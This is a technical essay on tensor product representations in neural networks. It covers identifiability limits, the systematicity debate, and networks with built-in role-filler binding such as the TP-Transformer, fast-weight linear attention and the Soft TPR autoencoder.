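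Some data can be divided into factors in more than one way. Width and height describe a rectangle completely, and so do area and the ratio of width to height. But changing one factor in one description can change both factors in the other. Doubling the area at a fixed ratio, for example, changes both width and height. Finding that a code supports clean edits under one description therefore does not show that this description is the only reasonable one, or the one the network relies on.

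Researchers have mostly tested trained networks on data that avoid these problems. Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles by hand, and chose six-symbol sequences and sentences with a fixed subject-verb-object structure to leave little doubt about what the networks had to represent. McCoy and colleagues covered a wider range, including arithmetic, logic and computer code, but acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could perform all of their tasks perfectly. Success in such cases shows that networks can represent a clear role-filler structure where one exists, but it is much weaker evidence about how they represent ordinary conversation or photographs.

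### Many role and filler vectors fit equally well

Even when the data do divide neatly, the vectors that an analyst recovers are not unique. Suppose a network's vectors have the form

h = W vec(f₁r₁ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ) + b

Choose any invertible matrices A and B, and replace every filler f with Af and every role r with Br. Each outer product becomes

(Af)(Br)ᵀ = A(frᵀ)Bᵀ

Stacking the columns of this grid gives (B ⊗ A) vec(frᵀ), where B ⊗ A is built like the earlier R ⊗ I. Replacing W with W(B ⊗ A)⁻¹ cancels the change, so h stays the same for every input.

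For example, let A be the identity matrix, and let B have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). This leaves the floor vector at (1, 0) and moves the wall vector from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The angle between the two roles grows from 45 to 90 degrees, although the network has not changed. Another choice of B would bring them within one degree of each other. Two analyses of one network could therefore fit it equally well but disagree about whether it represents the floor and the wall similarly. Likewise, the angle between the filler vectors for red and orange is not, by itself, a fact about the network.

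McCoy and colleagues include W to allow this freedom, which they compare to measuring height in metres or feet. That is reasonable for testing whether a network has role-filler structure at all, but it becomes a problem when someone draws conclusions from a plot of the learned role vectors.

Linear relations among the role vectors, or among the filler vectors, do still hold when the factors change. If the ceiling vector equals the wall vector minus the floor vector, it still does after multiplication by B. If one colour's vector lies halfway between two others, it stays halfway. Read-outs still work because the unbinding vectors change along with the roles, so reading out the colour of a red floor now gives Af, the new vector for red. The effect of changing the floor from red to blue stays exactly the same, because it is the difference between two of the network's own vectors and does not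 depend on how anyone factors them.

A perfect fit does not always show that roles share filler vectors. When the roles are independent, W can transform fillers with a different matrix for each role. Suppose the only colours are red and blue, each with a vector of two numbers. We can swap the two vectors on the wall alone and adjust the wall's matrix to compensate. The fit is still perfect, but red on the floor now has the same filler vector as blue on the wall. In general, if the filler vectors are all linearly independent, any matching of fillers between roles fits equally well, so the claim that red has one vector everywhere can't be tested.

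The statement is much stronger with ten colours and only two numbers for each. A two-by-two matrix is fully determined by what it does to two independent colours, so the other eight must fit without further adjustment. McCoy and colleagues recognise that their method can find solutions that look like TPRs but actually treat each pair as atomic. They check for this by fitting the TPR without some of the pairs and then testing it on those pairs.

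A good fit also doesn't show which binding method the network uses, because circular convolution and the other major methods of binding vectors are all special cases of a linearly transformed TPR, with suitable choices of the vectors and W. McCoy and colleagues accept this because their hypothesis concerns what the methods have in common, which is that they multiply fillers by roles and add the results.

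The designer of an autoencoder can fix the role vectors in advance, but this removes only part of the freedom. If the decoder begins with an unrestricted linear layer, that layer can absorb any invertible change to the fillers.

### Nothing in the algebra names the roles

An ordinary user depends most on the fifth premise, because a code that is easy to separate into parts is not much help if those parts mean nothing to them.

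A single grid is compatible with many sets of roles. With the floor and wall vectors from before, the grid with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) contains red and blue. If the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the fillers would be the grid's columns, (4, 3) and (3, 1), and the first role would hold the sum of the floor and wall colours. A fixed list of permitted colours helps to exclude this reading, because (4, 3) may not be on it. Over a whole dataset, ten floor colours and ten wall colours can produce up to 55 different sums, which is too many for a list of ten.

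Even when a model divides its code correctly, the parts have no labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this point in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* about diagrams of neural networks, in which each node carries a label such as "A&B". The labels are for the reader, and swapping them would not change the network's behaviour. Similarly, a learned role might correspond to the floor colour, the wall colour or some combination that is useful for reconstructing images but has no name in English. Finding out which requires changing one factor at a time in the input and seeing which read-out responds.

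Training can bring the roles closer to familiar human categories. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that disentangled representations cannot be learned without supervision or other built-in assumptions, so they train on pairs of images that differ in some known factors. The human categories then come from that training signal. Slot codes also need supervision or other built-in assumptions, for the same reason.

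### The challenge from systematicity

Reading a filler out of a code explains a network's behaviour only if the filler helps produce that behaviour. Philosophers and cognitive scientists began arguing in the late 1980s over whether a filler could do this. At the time, researchers were promoting neural networks as models of the mind under the name connectionism.

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that such models could not account for systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. People who can think that John loves the girl, for example, can also think that the girl loves John. Systematicity is easy to explain in "classical" models, which work like conventional computer programs, because they build both thoughts from the same symbols and their operations depend on how the symbols are arranged.

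Consider two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" physically contains A, and this one rule covers every conjunction. The connectionist machine has a node for "A and B" with a connection to a node for A. Activity in the first node causes activity in the second, but neither node is part of the other, and the inference from "C and D" to C needs a separate connection.

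Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that spreading each node over many units would not help, because the parts of an activity pattern are constituents only if each has a meaning that contributes to the meaning of the whole. They claimed that the mind is Classical at the level of thoughts, whatever its neurons are doing, so they had no objection to neural networks as hardware for a Classical system.

Tensor product representations (TPRs) were Smolensky's answer. In a TPR, the vectors for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" consist of the same fillers and roles in different pairings, so a network that can represent one sentence has the fillers and roles it needs to represent the other. The constituents are themselves patterns of activity with meanings. But Smolensky did not want his networks to process these patterns by applying symbolic rules in sequence. He expected that merely implementing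 a symbolic system in a network would make the system faster and more tolerant of faulty hardware but leave it "just as brittle".

### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published in 1990) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that Smolensky faced a dilemma. His networks would leave systematicity unexplained if they did not respond to constituents, and would only be implementing a Classical system if they did.

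The argument depends on what counts as a constituent. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, gives two conditions for a Classical constituent: its meaning is part of the meaning of the whole, and it physically occurs whenever the whole does. "Girl" satisfies both in the written sentence "John loves the girl". The colours in a superposed vector can fail the second condition. With the role vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the code for the room with a red floor and a blue wall is (4, 3, −2, 1), and neither red, (1, 2), nor blue, (3, 1), occurs in it. Later units respond to the numbers 4, 3, −2 and 1. On Fodor and McLaughlin's view, the colours are only imaginary components of such a code and so cannot cause anything.

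One could reply that unbinding makes the colours explicit, but Chalmers notes that if every operation had to begin by unbinding, the network would just be implementing a Classical process. Operations can instead act directly on the whole code, and he tested this with a small network that compressed sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers each. With five choices for each of the subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network learned to convert the codes of 75 active sentences into those of their passive counterparts, and then converted all 50 remaining sentences correctly without extracting any words. The conversion worked equally well from passive to active.

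This is a good counterexample to the claim that structure-sensitive processing requires explicit constituents, but it is a limited test of systematicity. The compressing network had already learned all 250 sentences, and with 75 random examples the second network had almost certainly been trained on every word in every position. Chalmers himself points out that people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

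For TPRs, the same point follows from the algebra, without any training. We can derive the earlier matrix that exchanges the floor and wall colours by multiplying together the steps of a longer procedure: unbind each colour, then bind it to the other surface. The longer procedure produces red and blue explicitly along the way and the single matrix never does, yet both give the same answer for every pair of colours. Whether a colour is produced explicitly therefore depends on how the calculation is carried out, even when the function is the same.

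This weakens the causal objection, in my view of the mathematics at least as far as interpretation is concerned.

On a common account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Replacing the red component of a code with blue, while leaving the rest unchanged, changes what the matrix produces, so the component is a cause in this sense. The replacement acts through the activities of individual units, but changing a symbol in an ordinary computer also acts through voltages. Researchers can make such replacements in trained networks and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

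Fodor and McLaughlin also objected, in a passage Chalmers quotes at length, that showing a network *can* be systematic is not enough, because systematicity seems to be a law of human thought. Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" exactly when it can represent "b loves a". But he could just as easily wire one that links "a loves b" to something unrelated, such as "the last of the Mohicans", so the architecture doesn't explain why minds are always systematic.

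Chalmers replied that a differently wired brain might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. Whether it is an accident depends on whether normal development reliably leads to the right wiring. A complete connectionist theory would need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why development produces it. He thought connectionists had done only the first.

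Trained networks provide some evidence about the missing half, but it is mixed. McCoy and colleagues find role-filler structure in many networks that were not designed to have it. But they also discuss an experiment by Kim and Linzen (2020), in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. A network may develop compositional codes only for the combinations it has encountered. Its representations would then look systematic to an analyst, but its abilities would fall short of the law that Fodor and McLaughlin had in mind.

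Philosophers never settled the dispute. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, sides with Smolensky and argues that tensor products can explain systematicity without implementing a Classical architecture. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected the solution, observing that Smolensky's vectors encode Classical trees. Other critics denied the premise that thought is systematic, and *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the original challenge against them.

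### Three positions on symbols

Much of the disagreement is about how a symbolic description relates to the underlying network. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) distinguished several positions, three of which matter most here.

- **Implementationalism** holds that the symbolic description is exactly right at its own level. A program written in the language Lisp exactly describes what a computer running it does, and the circuits only explain how.
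- **Eliminativism** holds that symbolic descriptions have no systematic relation to what the network does, so a science of the mind can discard them. (Fodor and Pylyshyn use the same word for the more radical view that psychology can do without representations.)
- **Limitivism**, Smolensky's own position, holds that symbolic descriptions are approximately right under certain conditions, and that the network's own mathematics explains when and why.

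He modeled limitivism on physics. Newton's laws are not exactly true, but engineers rely on them, and quantum theory explains why they work so well for large, slow objects. In the same way, a network might approach a symbol system as its number of units grows, as it trains for longer, or as the overlap between its stored vectors shrinks towards zero. In a TPR, crosstalk disappears in this last limit.

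Smolensky complained that readers tended to recognise only the two extremes. One commentator on his article took him for an eliminativist, and another described his view as strongly implementational.

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism for today's language models. Part of their evidence comes from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. Although the decoder was trained only on GPT-OSS's own vectors, its accuracy was 0.71 on those vectors and 0.96 on TPR approximations of them. They conclude that GPT-OSS realises a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the TPR supplies a cleaner version of that structure.

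An implementationalist could accept that result. The TPR approximation is calculated from the correct words and roles, so it can restore information that the model's own vector has blurred. A noisy implementation of a symbol system would show the same pattern. A commentary published with Smolensky's 1988 article had already made a similar objection, that people's imperfect reasoning does not show that the brain lacks a real symbolic system. To separate the two positions, one would have to show that the deviations follow predictably from the network's mathematics or that they do something useful.

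McCoy and colleagues suspect that the deviations from a symbolic code are useful, perhaps because they let a network combine strict structure with the fuzzier statistical patterns of language. That would make it harder to interpret networks through their roles and fillers. If the deviations are only noise, they reduce accuracy somewhat, but if they contribute to the network's abilities, even a perfect list of its roles and fillers would leave out part of what it computes.

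## Networks trained to use exact tensor product codes

Researchers can build the outer product into a network and let training choose the role and filler vectors, instead of looking for roles and fillers in a finished network. Smolensky originally chose these vectors by hand. In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), Smolensky, Lee and colleagues worked out how logical inference could run on TPRs, with examples from bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about very short stories. Networks that learned their own vectors soon followed.

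A network that computes outer products can be trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. It needs only a gradient for each vector. If G contains the gradients for the entries of the matrix frᵀ, the gradient for f is Gr and the gradient for r is Gᵀf. Training changes f and r separately, and the network multiplies them again for every input, so the code remains an exact outer product however much the vectors change.

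### Choosing from a list of roles and a list of fillers

Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, started from BiDAF, a strong question-answering network, and replaced the layer that encodes each word in its context. The new layer has a list of 100 filler vectors and a list of 20 role vectors, each ten numbers long. None of them means anything before training. For each word, the layer does the following:

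1. It calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for every filler and every role, using the word itself and the code of the previous word.
2. It adds up the filler vectors according to their weights, and does the same with the role vectors.
3. It takes the outer product of the two results and passes the ten-by-ten grid to later layers.

This kind of weighted choice is called soft attention. Unlike codebook quantisation, it gives a usable gradient for training directly, but it also mixes the listed vectors together. Suppose the lists contain only the fillers red, (1, 2), and blue, (3, 1), and the roles floor, (1, 0), and wall, (1, 1). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the colours and 0.8 and 0.2 for the surfaces, the filler is (1.2, 1.9), the role is (1, 0.2), and the grid has rows (1.2, 0.24) and (1.9, 0.38). This is still an exact outer product, but it is a mixture of all four pairs: 0.72 of red/floor,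 0.18 of red/wall, 0.08 of blue/floor and 0.02 of blue/wall.

Palangi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss. For a set of weights a₁, a₂ and so on, it is

Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢ² − 1)²

The first term is zero only if every weight is 0 or 1, and the second only if the squared weights add up to 1. Both are therefore zero when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of about 0.05, while two weights of 0.5 give 0.375. The penalty applies only during training, so the trained network can still produce weights between 0 and 1.

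This network only binds one pair per word, whereas a full TPR also needs to sum the bound pairs and unbind them. Adding a sharply chosen blue wall, with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1), to the blurred red floor gives rows (4.2, 3.24) and (2.9, 1.38). Unbinding with the floor's vector, (1, −1), gives (0.96, 1.52), and unbinding with the wall's, (0, 1), gives (3.24, 1.38). These are recognisable as red and blue respectively, but neither is exact, even though the role vectors are independent.

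Huang, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling*, built an image-captioning network around unbinding. One part produces a grid for the caption, another produces an unbinding vector for the next word, and their product determines the word. On the COCO dataset of captioned photographs, the network scored 0.305 on BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words match human captions, compared with 0.292 for a standard recurrent network. They called the network "TPR-capable" because training could make the grid a sum of outer products, as in a TPR, but nothing forced it to. *Attentive Tensor Product Learning* (2018) used attention to learn the unbinding vectors and added tagging and parsing to the tasks.

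For question answering, binding made little difference to accuracy. On the test set of SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, Palangi and colleagues' network scored 76.3 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and BiDAF scored 76.8. They concluded that a network can be made readable without losing accuracy. But their evidence for readability and their evidence for accuracy come from different versions of the network. The version they tested for accuracy had 600 fillers, 100 roles and an extra gating mechanism, while the one they interpreted had 100 fillers and 20 roles.

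### A memory made of bound triples

In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network that binds, adds and unbinds. It reads a story one sentence at a time and keeps a memory that starts as all zeros. Small networks turn a sentence such as "Mary went to the kitchen" into three vectors, one each for Mary, the relation "is at" and the kitchen. The network multiplies every combination of entries, one from each vector, and adds the resulting three-dimensional array to its memory. Mary and the relation together act as the role, and the kitchen is the filler.

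For the question "Where is Mary?", other small networks produce two unbinding vectors, one for Mary and one for the relation. If training has matched them to the stored vectors, multiplying the memory by both returns a vector close to the one for the kitchen. The network can start another look-up from that answer and do up to three in all, so it can follow a chain of facts.

When Mary moves, the network unbinds her old location, subtracts the triple containing it, and then adds the new triple, so that she isn't stored in two places. One further operation moves the old location to a different relation. Another stores the link in reverse, so that "John is left of Mary" can also yield "Mary is right of John".

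The network had an average error rate of 1.34% when trained on all 20 bAbI tasks together. The best previous system, a neural network with a separate memory bank, had an error rate of 6.4%. Schlag and Schmidhuber caution that their network received whole sentences, which makes the problem slightly easier than reading word by word. They also tested systematicity by adding new names to eight of the tasks. One name appeared in only one task during training, yet the network handled it well in the others.

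Park, Choi and Lee (2024), in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, ran a similar test on Schlag and Schmidhuber's network. When they swapped names between tasks, so that each task used names that had not appeared in it during training, the network's error rose from 0.79% to 8.74%. They attributed the increase to the small networks that split a sentence into roles and fillers, since exact algebra cannot correct badly chosen vectors.

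Their solution makes the role and filler vectors compete for the input. Each part of the input divides its attention among the vectors being built, so more attention to one leaves less for the others. This process can repeat several times. The method lowered the error on swapped names to 5.61%, and in a newer TPR memory network it lowered that error from 2.85% to 1.21%.

### Linear attention is the same sum

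Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain a memory much like this one. An attention layer gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a key vector k, a value vector v and a query vector q. It takes the dot product of the current query with each key, uses softmax to turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed what happens without the softmax. The output for a query q can then be regrouped:

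v₁(k₁·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ)q

The bracket on the right is a TPR, with values as fillers and keys as roles, and the query is the unbinding vector. If the values are red and blue and the keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the bracket is the same grid as before, with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). The query (1, −1) has dot products of 1 and 0 with the keys, so both sides give red.

The regrouping matters in practice because the grid stays the same size however long the text is. Softmax attention has to keep every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text. The drawback of a fixed size is that crosstalk becomes unavoidable once a text has more tokens than there are numbers in each key.

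Practical linear transformers also pass keys and queries through a function that makes their numbers positive, then divide by the total weight. If every number is strictly positive, so is every dot product, and each read-out contains a little of every stored value. A query can no longer use a negative entry, as in (1, −1), to cancel an unwanted value. Schlag and colleagues reduced the interference by using the delta rule instead of plain addition. Before storing a value v, the layer retrieves v̄, the value the key currently returns, and adds only β(v − v̄)kᵀ, where the network chooses β, the strength of the correction. The story network does much the same when it subtracts Mary's old location.

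This identity let Park and colleagues add their competitive attention to a linear transformer. Its accuracy on questions about single objects in simple pictures rose from 69.3% to 98.9%. On Wikipedia text, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, fell only slightly, from 37.5 to 37.2.

The identity is exact, but it doesn't give the keys meanings that people would recognise as roles. It also describes the temporary memory inside an attention layer, not the vectors that the layer passes on. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) fits TPRs to those vectors in a network with no built-in TPRs.

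### Binding inside transformers

Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) introduced the TP-Transformer in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*. It adds a role vector to ordinary softmax attention. Each layer has eight attention heads working in parallel. Each head retrieves a filler from other positions and binds it to a role computed at its own position, and the layer then sums the results.

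Schlag and colleagues argued that ordinary attention layers suffer from the binding problem. Suppose a network represents (a/b)/(c/d) by having the position for a attend to b, the position for c attend to d, and a third position then attend equally to those two positions. If the layers only add, the result is the same as for (a/d)/(c/b). Multiplying each retrieved item by a role specific to its position removes the ambiguity. The argument is sound for this simplified network, but real transformers also have several heads and nonlinear layers between the attention steps. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that these might resolve the ambiguity, but say it is uncertain how cleanly.

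The TP-Transformer keeps only the diagonal of the outer product, which it computes by multiplying corresponding numbers in the two vectors. With 64 numbers per vector, the full product would take 4,096 numbers per head. For the red floor and blue wall, the diagonal code is (1, 0) + (3, 1) = (4, 1), and swapping the colours gives (4, 2). The code still distinguishes the two rooms but is too small for exact unbinding. It is a linearly transformed TPR, as defined earlier, in which W discards everything off the diagonal.

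On the Mathematics Dataset, which covers 56 types of problem from arithmetic to calculus, the TP-Transformer answered 81.92% of the standard test questions correctly, compared with 79.54% for an ordinary transformer. But the TP-Transformer had 49.1 million weights and the ordinary transformer had 44.2 million. A TP-Transformer with 43.0 million weights scored 80.52%, so more than half of the advantage disappeared at roughly equal size. On questions beyond the training range, this smaller version scored 52.04%, below the ordinary transformer's 53.28%.

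A later analysis, *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021), reports a much wider gap on mixed arithmetic, about 83% to 61%. The TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the ordinary Transformer for 700,000, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of binding.

Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, went back to choosing roles from a list, with 50 role vectors in each layer. They kept the multiplication of corresponding numbers, which takes less computation. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, their network scored 35.84 on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words with a human summary. An ordinary transformer scored 34.46, and the original TP-Transformer, whose roles can be any vector, scored 32.01. On CNN and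 Daily Mail articles, where summaries copy more from the text, the ordinary transformer scored slightly higher, 41.22 to 41.01.

Of the three networks, the one that multiplied by a role from a short list did best, followed by the one that did not multiply, and then the one that multiplied by an unrestricted role. For summarisation at least, restricting roles to a list seems to have mattered more than the multiplication.

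### What the learned roles meant

None of these networks received labels for its roles, so researchers had to work out afterwards what the roles meant. Some of their claims rest on counts over many cases and others on examples they looked through:

| Network | Measured | Judged from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Palangi and colleagues, question answering | 96% of words that strongly selected role 9 were determiners ("the", "a") | Fillers that mean "occupation" or "geopolitical unit" |
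| Huang and colleagues, captioning | Two groups of unbinding vectors separated noun-like from verb-like words, with 88–98% agreement for seven of eight word classes | Ten finer groups, from 100 captions |
| Schlag and Schmidhuber, stories | Accuracy with new names | Groups of vectors for people and events |
| Schlag and colleagues, mathematics | No score for the roles | Numerator and denominator roles, from one head on 128 problems |
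| Jiang and colleagues, summaries | How well classifiers could predict grammar from roles and fillers | None |
| Park and colleagues, recall of word pairs | Disentanglement scores | Plots of similarity between roles |

Palangi and colleagues' counts are the most detailed evidence that learned roles can match grammar. Role 6 distinguished subjects from objects. It had a high weight for 111 of 124 uses of "he" and all 77 of "they", but for only 1 of 27 uses of "him" and none of 34 of "them". But a role can reliably indicate a category while covering few of its members. Of the words to which the network assigned role 17, 82% were verbs or adjectives, but it assigned that role to only 4% of verbs.

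The interpretations of the fillers are less convincing. Palangi and colleagues describe filler 29 as the one for months, but the words closest to it are mostly years, along with "kilometre", "mile" and "slavery". Anyone who looks for a theme in such a list is likely to find one and overlook the exceptions.

A more basic problem with crediting the outer product for these results is that Palangi and colleagues read the weights over the two lists, which the network calculates before it binds anything. Those weights are close to one-hot, so a word's role is the entry with the largest weight. A network that chose from the same lists but concatenated the two vectors, instead of taking their outer product, might be just as readable.

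Jiang and colleagues' measurements only partly support their claim that roles hold grammar and fillers hold meaning. In the last layer, classifiers predicted the next word's part of speech with an F1 score of 56.0 from the roles and 73.9 from the fillers, and they also did better with the fillers on the other two grammatical tests. This is expected because the network computes each role from its filler, so the role can't contain information that the filler lacks. The roles do specialise somewhat, since classifiers using them predicted names of people and places less well than parts of speech (42.2, against 76.1 for the fillers).

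Their roles are also more complex than a single list of 50 would be. More than 90% of the choices put over 0.98 of the weight on one entry, even though no penalty encouraged this. But each word gets eight such choices, one per head, which allows 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, combinations.

Good disentanglement did not guarantee working roles either. Park and colleagues trained a memory network to recall a word's partner from a list of pairs, and tested it on unseen combinations. In one setting, the network's codes scored 0.92 out of 1 for disentanglement, yet it failed the task. Its role vectors were far from orthogonal, and its unbinding vectors did not match the role vectors well. Competitive attention raised the disentanglement score only to 0.97, but it largely fixed both problems, and accuracy also rose.

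Most of this evidence is correlational. When asked what type of show *Doctor Who* is, Palangi and colleagues' network gave "Who" the filler it normally used for question words and answered "Time Lord", as if the question had been about a person. The mistaken filler plausibly caused the error, but it would have been a much better test to replace it with the filler for proper names and see whether the answer changed.

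### Why the work stayed with language and mathematics

Text suits this approach because it is already divided into words or characters when it reaches the network. The network has to assign each one a role, but it doesn't have to find them. In a picture of a room, by contrast, the colour of the floor is not a separate input, and one pixel may depend on colour, shape, lighting and viewpoint.

The training signal probably mattered as much. Every network described here learned from target outputs, whether answers, captions, summaries or the next word. To answer "Where is Mary?" correctly, a network has to keep her location separate from John's. Training on reconstruction alone does little to push an autoencoder toward separate roles. The few networks that used images also learned from captions or answers, and the captioning network started with features from a pretrained image classifier.

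Language also has categories, such as "determiner" and "subject", that researchers could compare with the learned roles. Using short stories kept the storage needed for training manageable. Schlag and Schmidhuber point out that training a tensor memory requires storing its contents at every step, which takes far more space than an ordinary recurrent network needs.

Newer work has mostly stayed within these limits. Shi's thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), includes a tensor product memory for answering questions that require combining several statements about where objects are relative to one another. That part of the thesis dates from 2022. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) constructs a transformer that uses TPRs for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any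 change to its weights. The construction proves that a transformer can work this way, but does not show whether training would produce one that does.

For images without target answers, Sun and colleagues instead relaxed the requirement that the code be an exact TPR.

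## The Soft TPR autoencoder

Sun and colleagues posted their model in December 2024 and gave two reasons for relaxing the requirement that codes be exact TPRs. The first is that exact TPRs are hard for a network to learn. Finite lists of fillers and roles allow only finitely many codes, which are isolated points in the space of possible vectors. In one of their examples, a square can be red or blue, and the only permitted codes are (1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 4, 2, 2, 3). Gradient descent changes an encoder's output in small steps, so almost none of the outputs along the way are TPRs.

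The other reason is that real data fit the role-filler form only roughly. Idioms are one example, and French liaison is another. The final t of "petit" is silent when the word is spoken alone but pronounced in "petit ami", and one linguistic analysis represents such consonants as a weighted sum of fillers in a single role.

Both difficulties come from the finite list of fillers, not from the outer product. The earlier question-answering and story networks computed exact outer products of vectors that could vary smoothly, so gradient descent did not have to reach isolated points. If any pair of numbers can represent a colour, every two-by-two grid is the exact TPR of some room. The list is still useful because it lets a reader identify a filler and correct small errors in it.

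### Codes that are nearly TPRs

A Soft TPR is any vector z whose distance from some exact TPR, T, is below a small positive number ε:

‖z − T‖ < ε

The distance is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Let E be the difference z − T. Unbinding role i from z gives

zuᵢ = Tuᵢ + Euᵢ = fᵢ + Euᵢ

so the error in the filler is Euᵢ. Each number in Euᵢ is the dot product of one row of E with uᵢ, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Squaring these numbers, adding them up and taking the square root gives

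|Euᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖ |uᵢ| < ε |uᵢ|

The read-out error for a role is therefore at most the code's distance from the exact TPR multiplied by the length of that role's unbinding vector.

For the room with a red floor and a blue wall, T has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). Suppose an encoder instead outputs z with the rows (4.1, 3) and (3, 0.9). Two entries are off by 0.1, so z is at a distance of about 0.14 from T.

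| Surface | Unbinding vector | Read-out | Error | Largest possible error | Nearest colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | (1, −1) | (1.1, 2.1) | 0.14 | 0.20 | Red, (1, 2) |
| Wall | (0, 1) | (3, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.14 | Blue, (3, 1) |

Replacing each read-out with the nearest colour in the codebook removes the error completely. This always works when the error is less than half the distance between the two closest colours. Red and blue are 2.24 apart, so each read-out can be off by up to 1.12, and z can be up to 0.79 away from T in any direction without either colour changing. A longer list of colours would leave smaller gaps between them.

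The definition sets no upper bound on ε. Every grid is within *some* distance of an exact TPR, so the term "Soft TPR" is meaningful only if ε is small compared with the gaps between fillers. The model penalizes this distance during training but does not enforce a limit on it.

### From picture to code and back

For each 3D Shapes image, the model does the following:

1. The encoder, a convolutional network, turns the image into z, which has 512 numbers arranged in 32 rows and 16 columns.
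2. The model multiplies z by the unbinding vectors of ten roles, which gives ten "soft fillers" of 32 numbers each.
3. It replaces each soft filler with the nearest of 57 vectors in a codebook that all the roles share.
4. It binds the chosen vectors to their roles and adds up the products. The result is an exact TPR, here called T*.
5. The decoder reconstructs the image from T*.

The decoder never receives z. The softness gives the encoder more flexibility during training, and other networks can later use z in place of T*. But no part of the loss rewards the encoder for storing useful information in the difference between z and T*, so training does little to teach the model to represent the ambiguous or irregular cases that partly motivated the definition.

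The role vectors are random and stay fixed during training. Sun and colleagues explain in an appendix that if the roles could be any linearly independent vectors, the model would have to invert a matrix to find their unbinding vectors. Random vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another avoid this because they are their own unbinding vectors. Ordinary training would soon spoil this property, although Sun and colleagues mention that a penalty could keep trained roles close to it. Fixing the roles probably does little harm, because a role gets its meaning from what the encoder assigns to it, and the encoder's last layer is linear, so it can adapt to any set of role vectors.

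With such roles, every unbinding vector has length 1 and the error bound is simply ε. T* is also the closest exact TPR to z. Sun and colleagues call their choice of fillers greedy, because the model picks each filler separately instead of comparing all the combinations. At right angles, however, the squared distance splits into one part for each role:

‖z − T*‖² = |f̃₁ − f₁|² + … + |f̃₁₀ − f₁₀|² + remainder

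Here f̃ᵢ is a soft filler and fᵢ is the codebook vector that replaces it. Choosing the best filler for each role therefore gives the best combination. The remainder comes from the part of z that does not correspond to any role. Ten fillers of 32 numbers each account for 320 of the 512 dimensions, which leaves 192.

Apart from those spare dimensions, the model is a slot autoencoder with a codebook and a fixed rotation applied to its representation. Besides an ordinary encoder and decoder, it learns only the codebook, which has 57 × 32 = 1,824 parameters on 3D Shapes. Training takes about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

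### What each part of the loss does

The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Form penalty | Squared distance between z and T* | Keeps z close to an exact TPR |
| Reconstruction | Squared error of the image decoded from T* | Makes the code carry the content of the image |
| Quantisation | Squared distance between each soft filler and its codebook vector | Brings the two closer together |
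| Swap reconstruction | Squared error after two images exchange one filler | Makes that filler control one factor |
| Cross-entropy | Whether the right role changed most between two images | Assigns each factor to its own role |

The form penalty overlaps heavily with the quantisation term because, by the equation above, both contain the same distances between soft fillers and codebook vectors. It also penalises the remainder, which could otherwise hold anything without affecting the decoder.

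The quantisation term consists of two terms from van den Oord and colleagues, which *Generative Models* (2026) calls the codebook loss and the commitment loss. The codebook loss moves the codebook vectors, and the commitment loss acts on the encoder's outputs. Sun and colleagues describe their constant β, which they set to 0.5, as the weight of the commitment loss, but their printed formula applies it to the codebook loss. If the program follows the formula, the quantisation term pulls the codebook towards the encoder's outputs half as strongly as it pulls the outputs towards the codebook.

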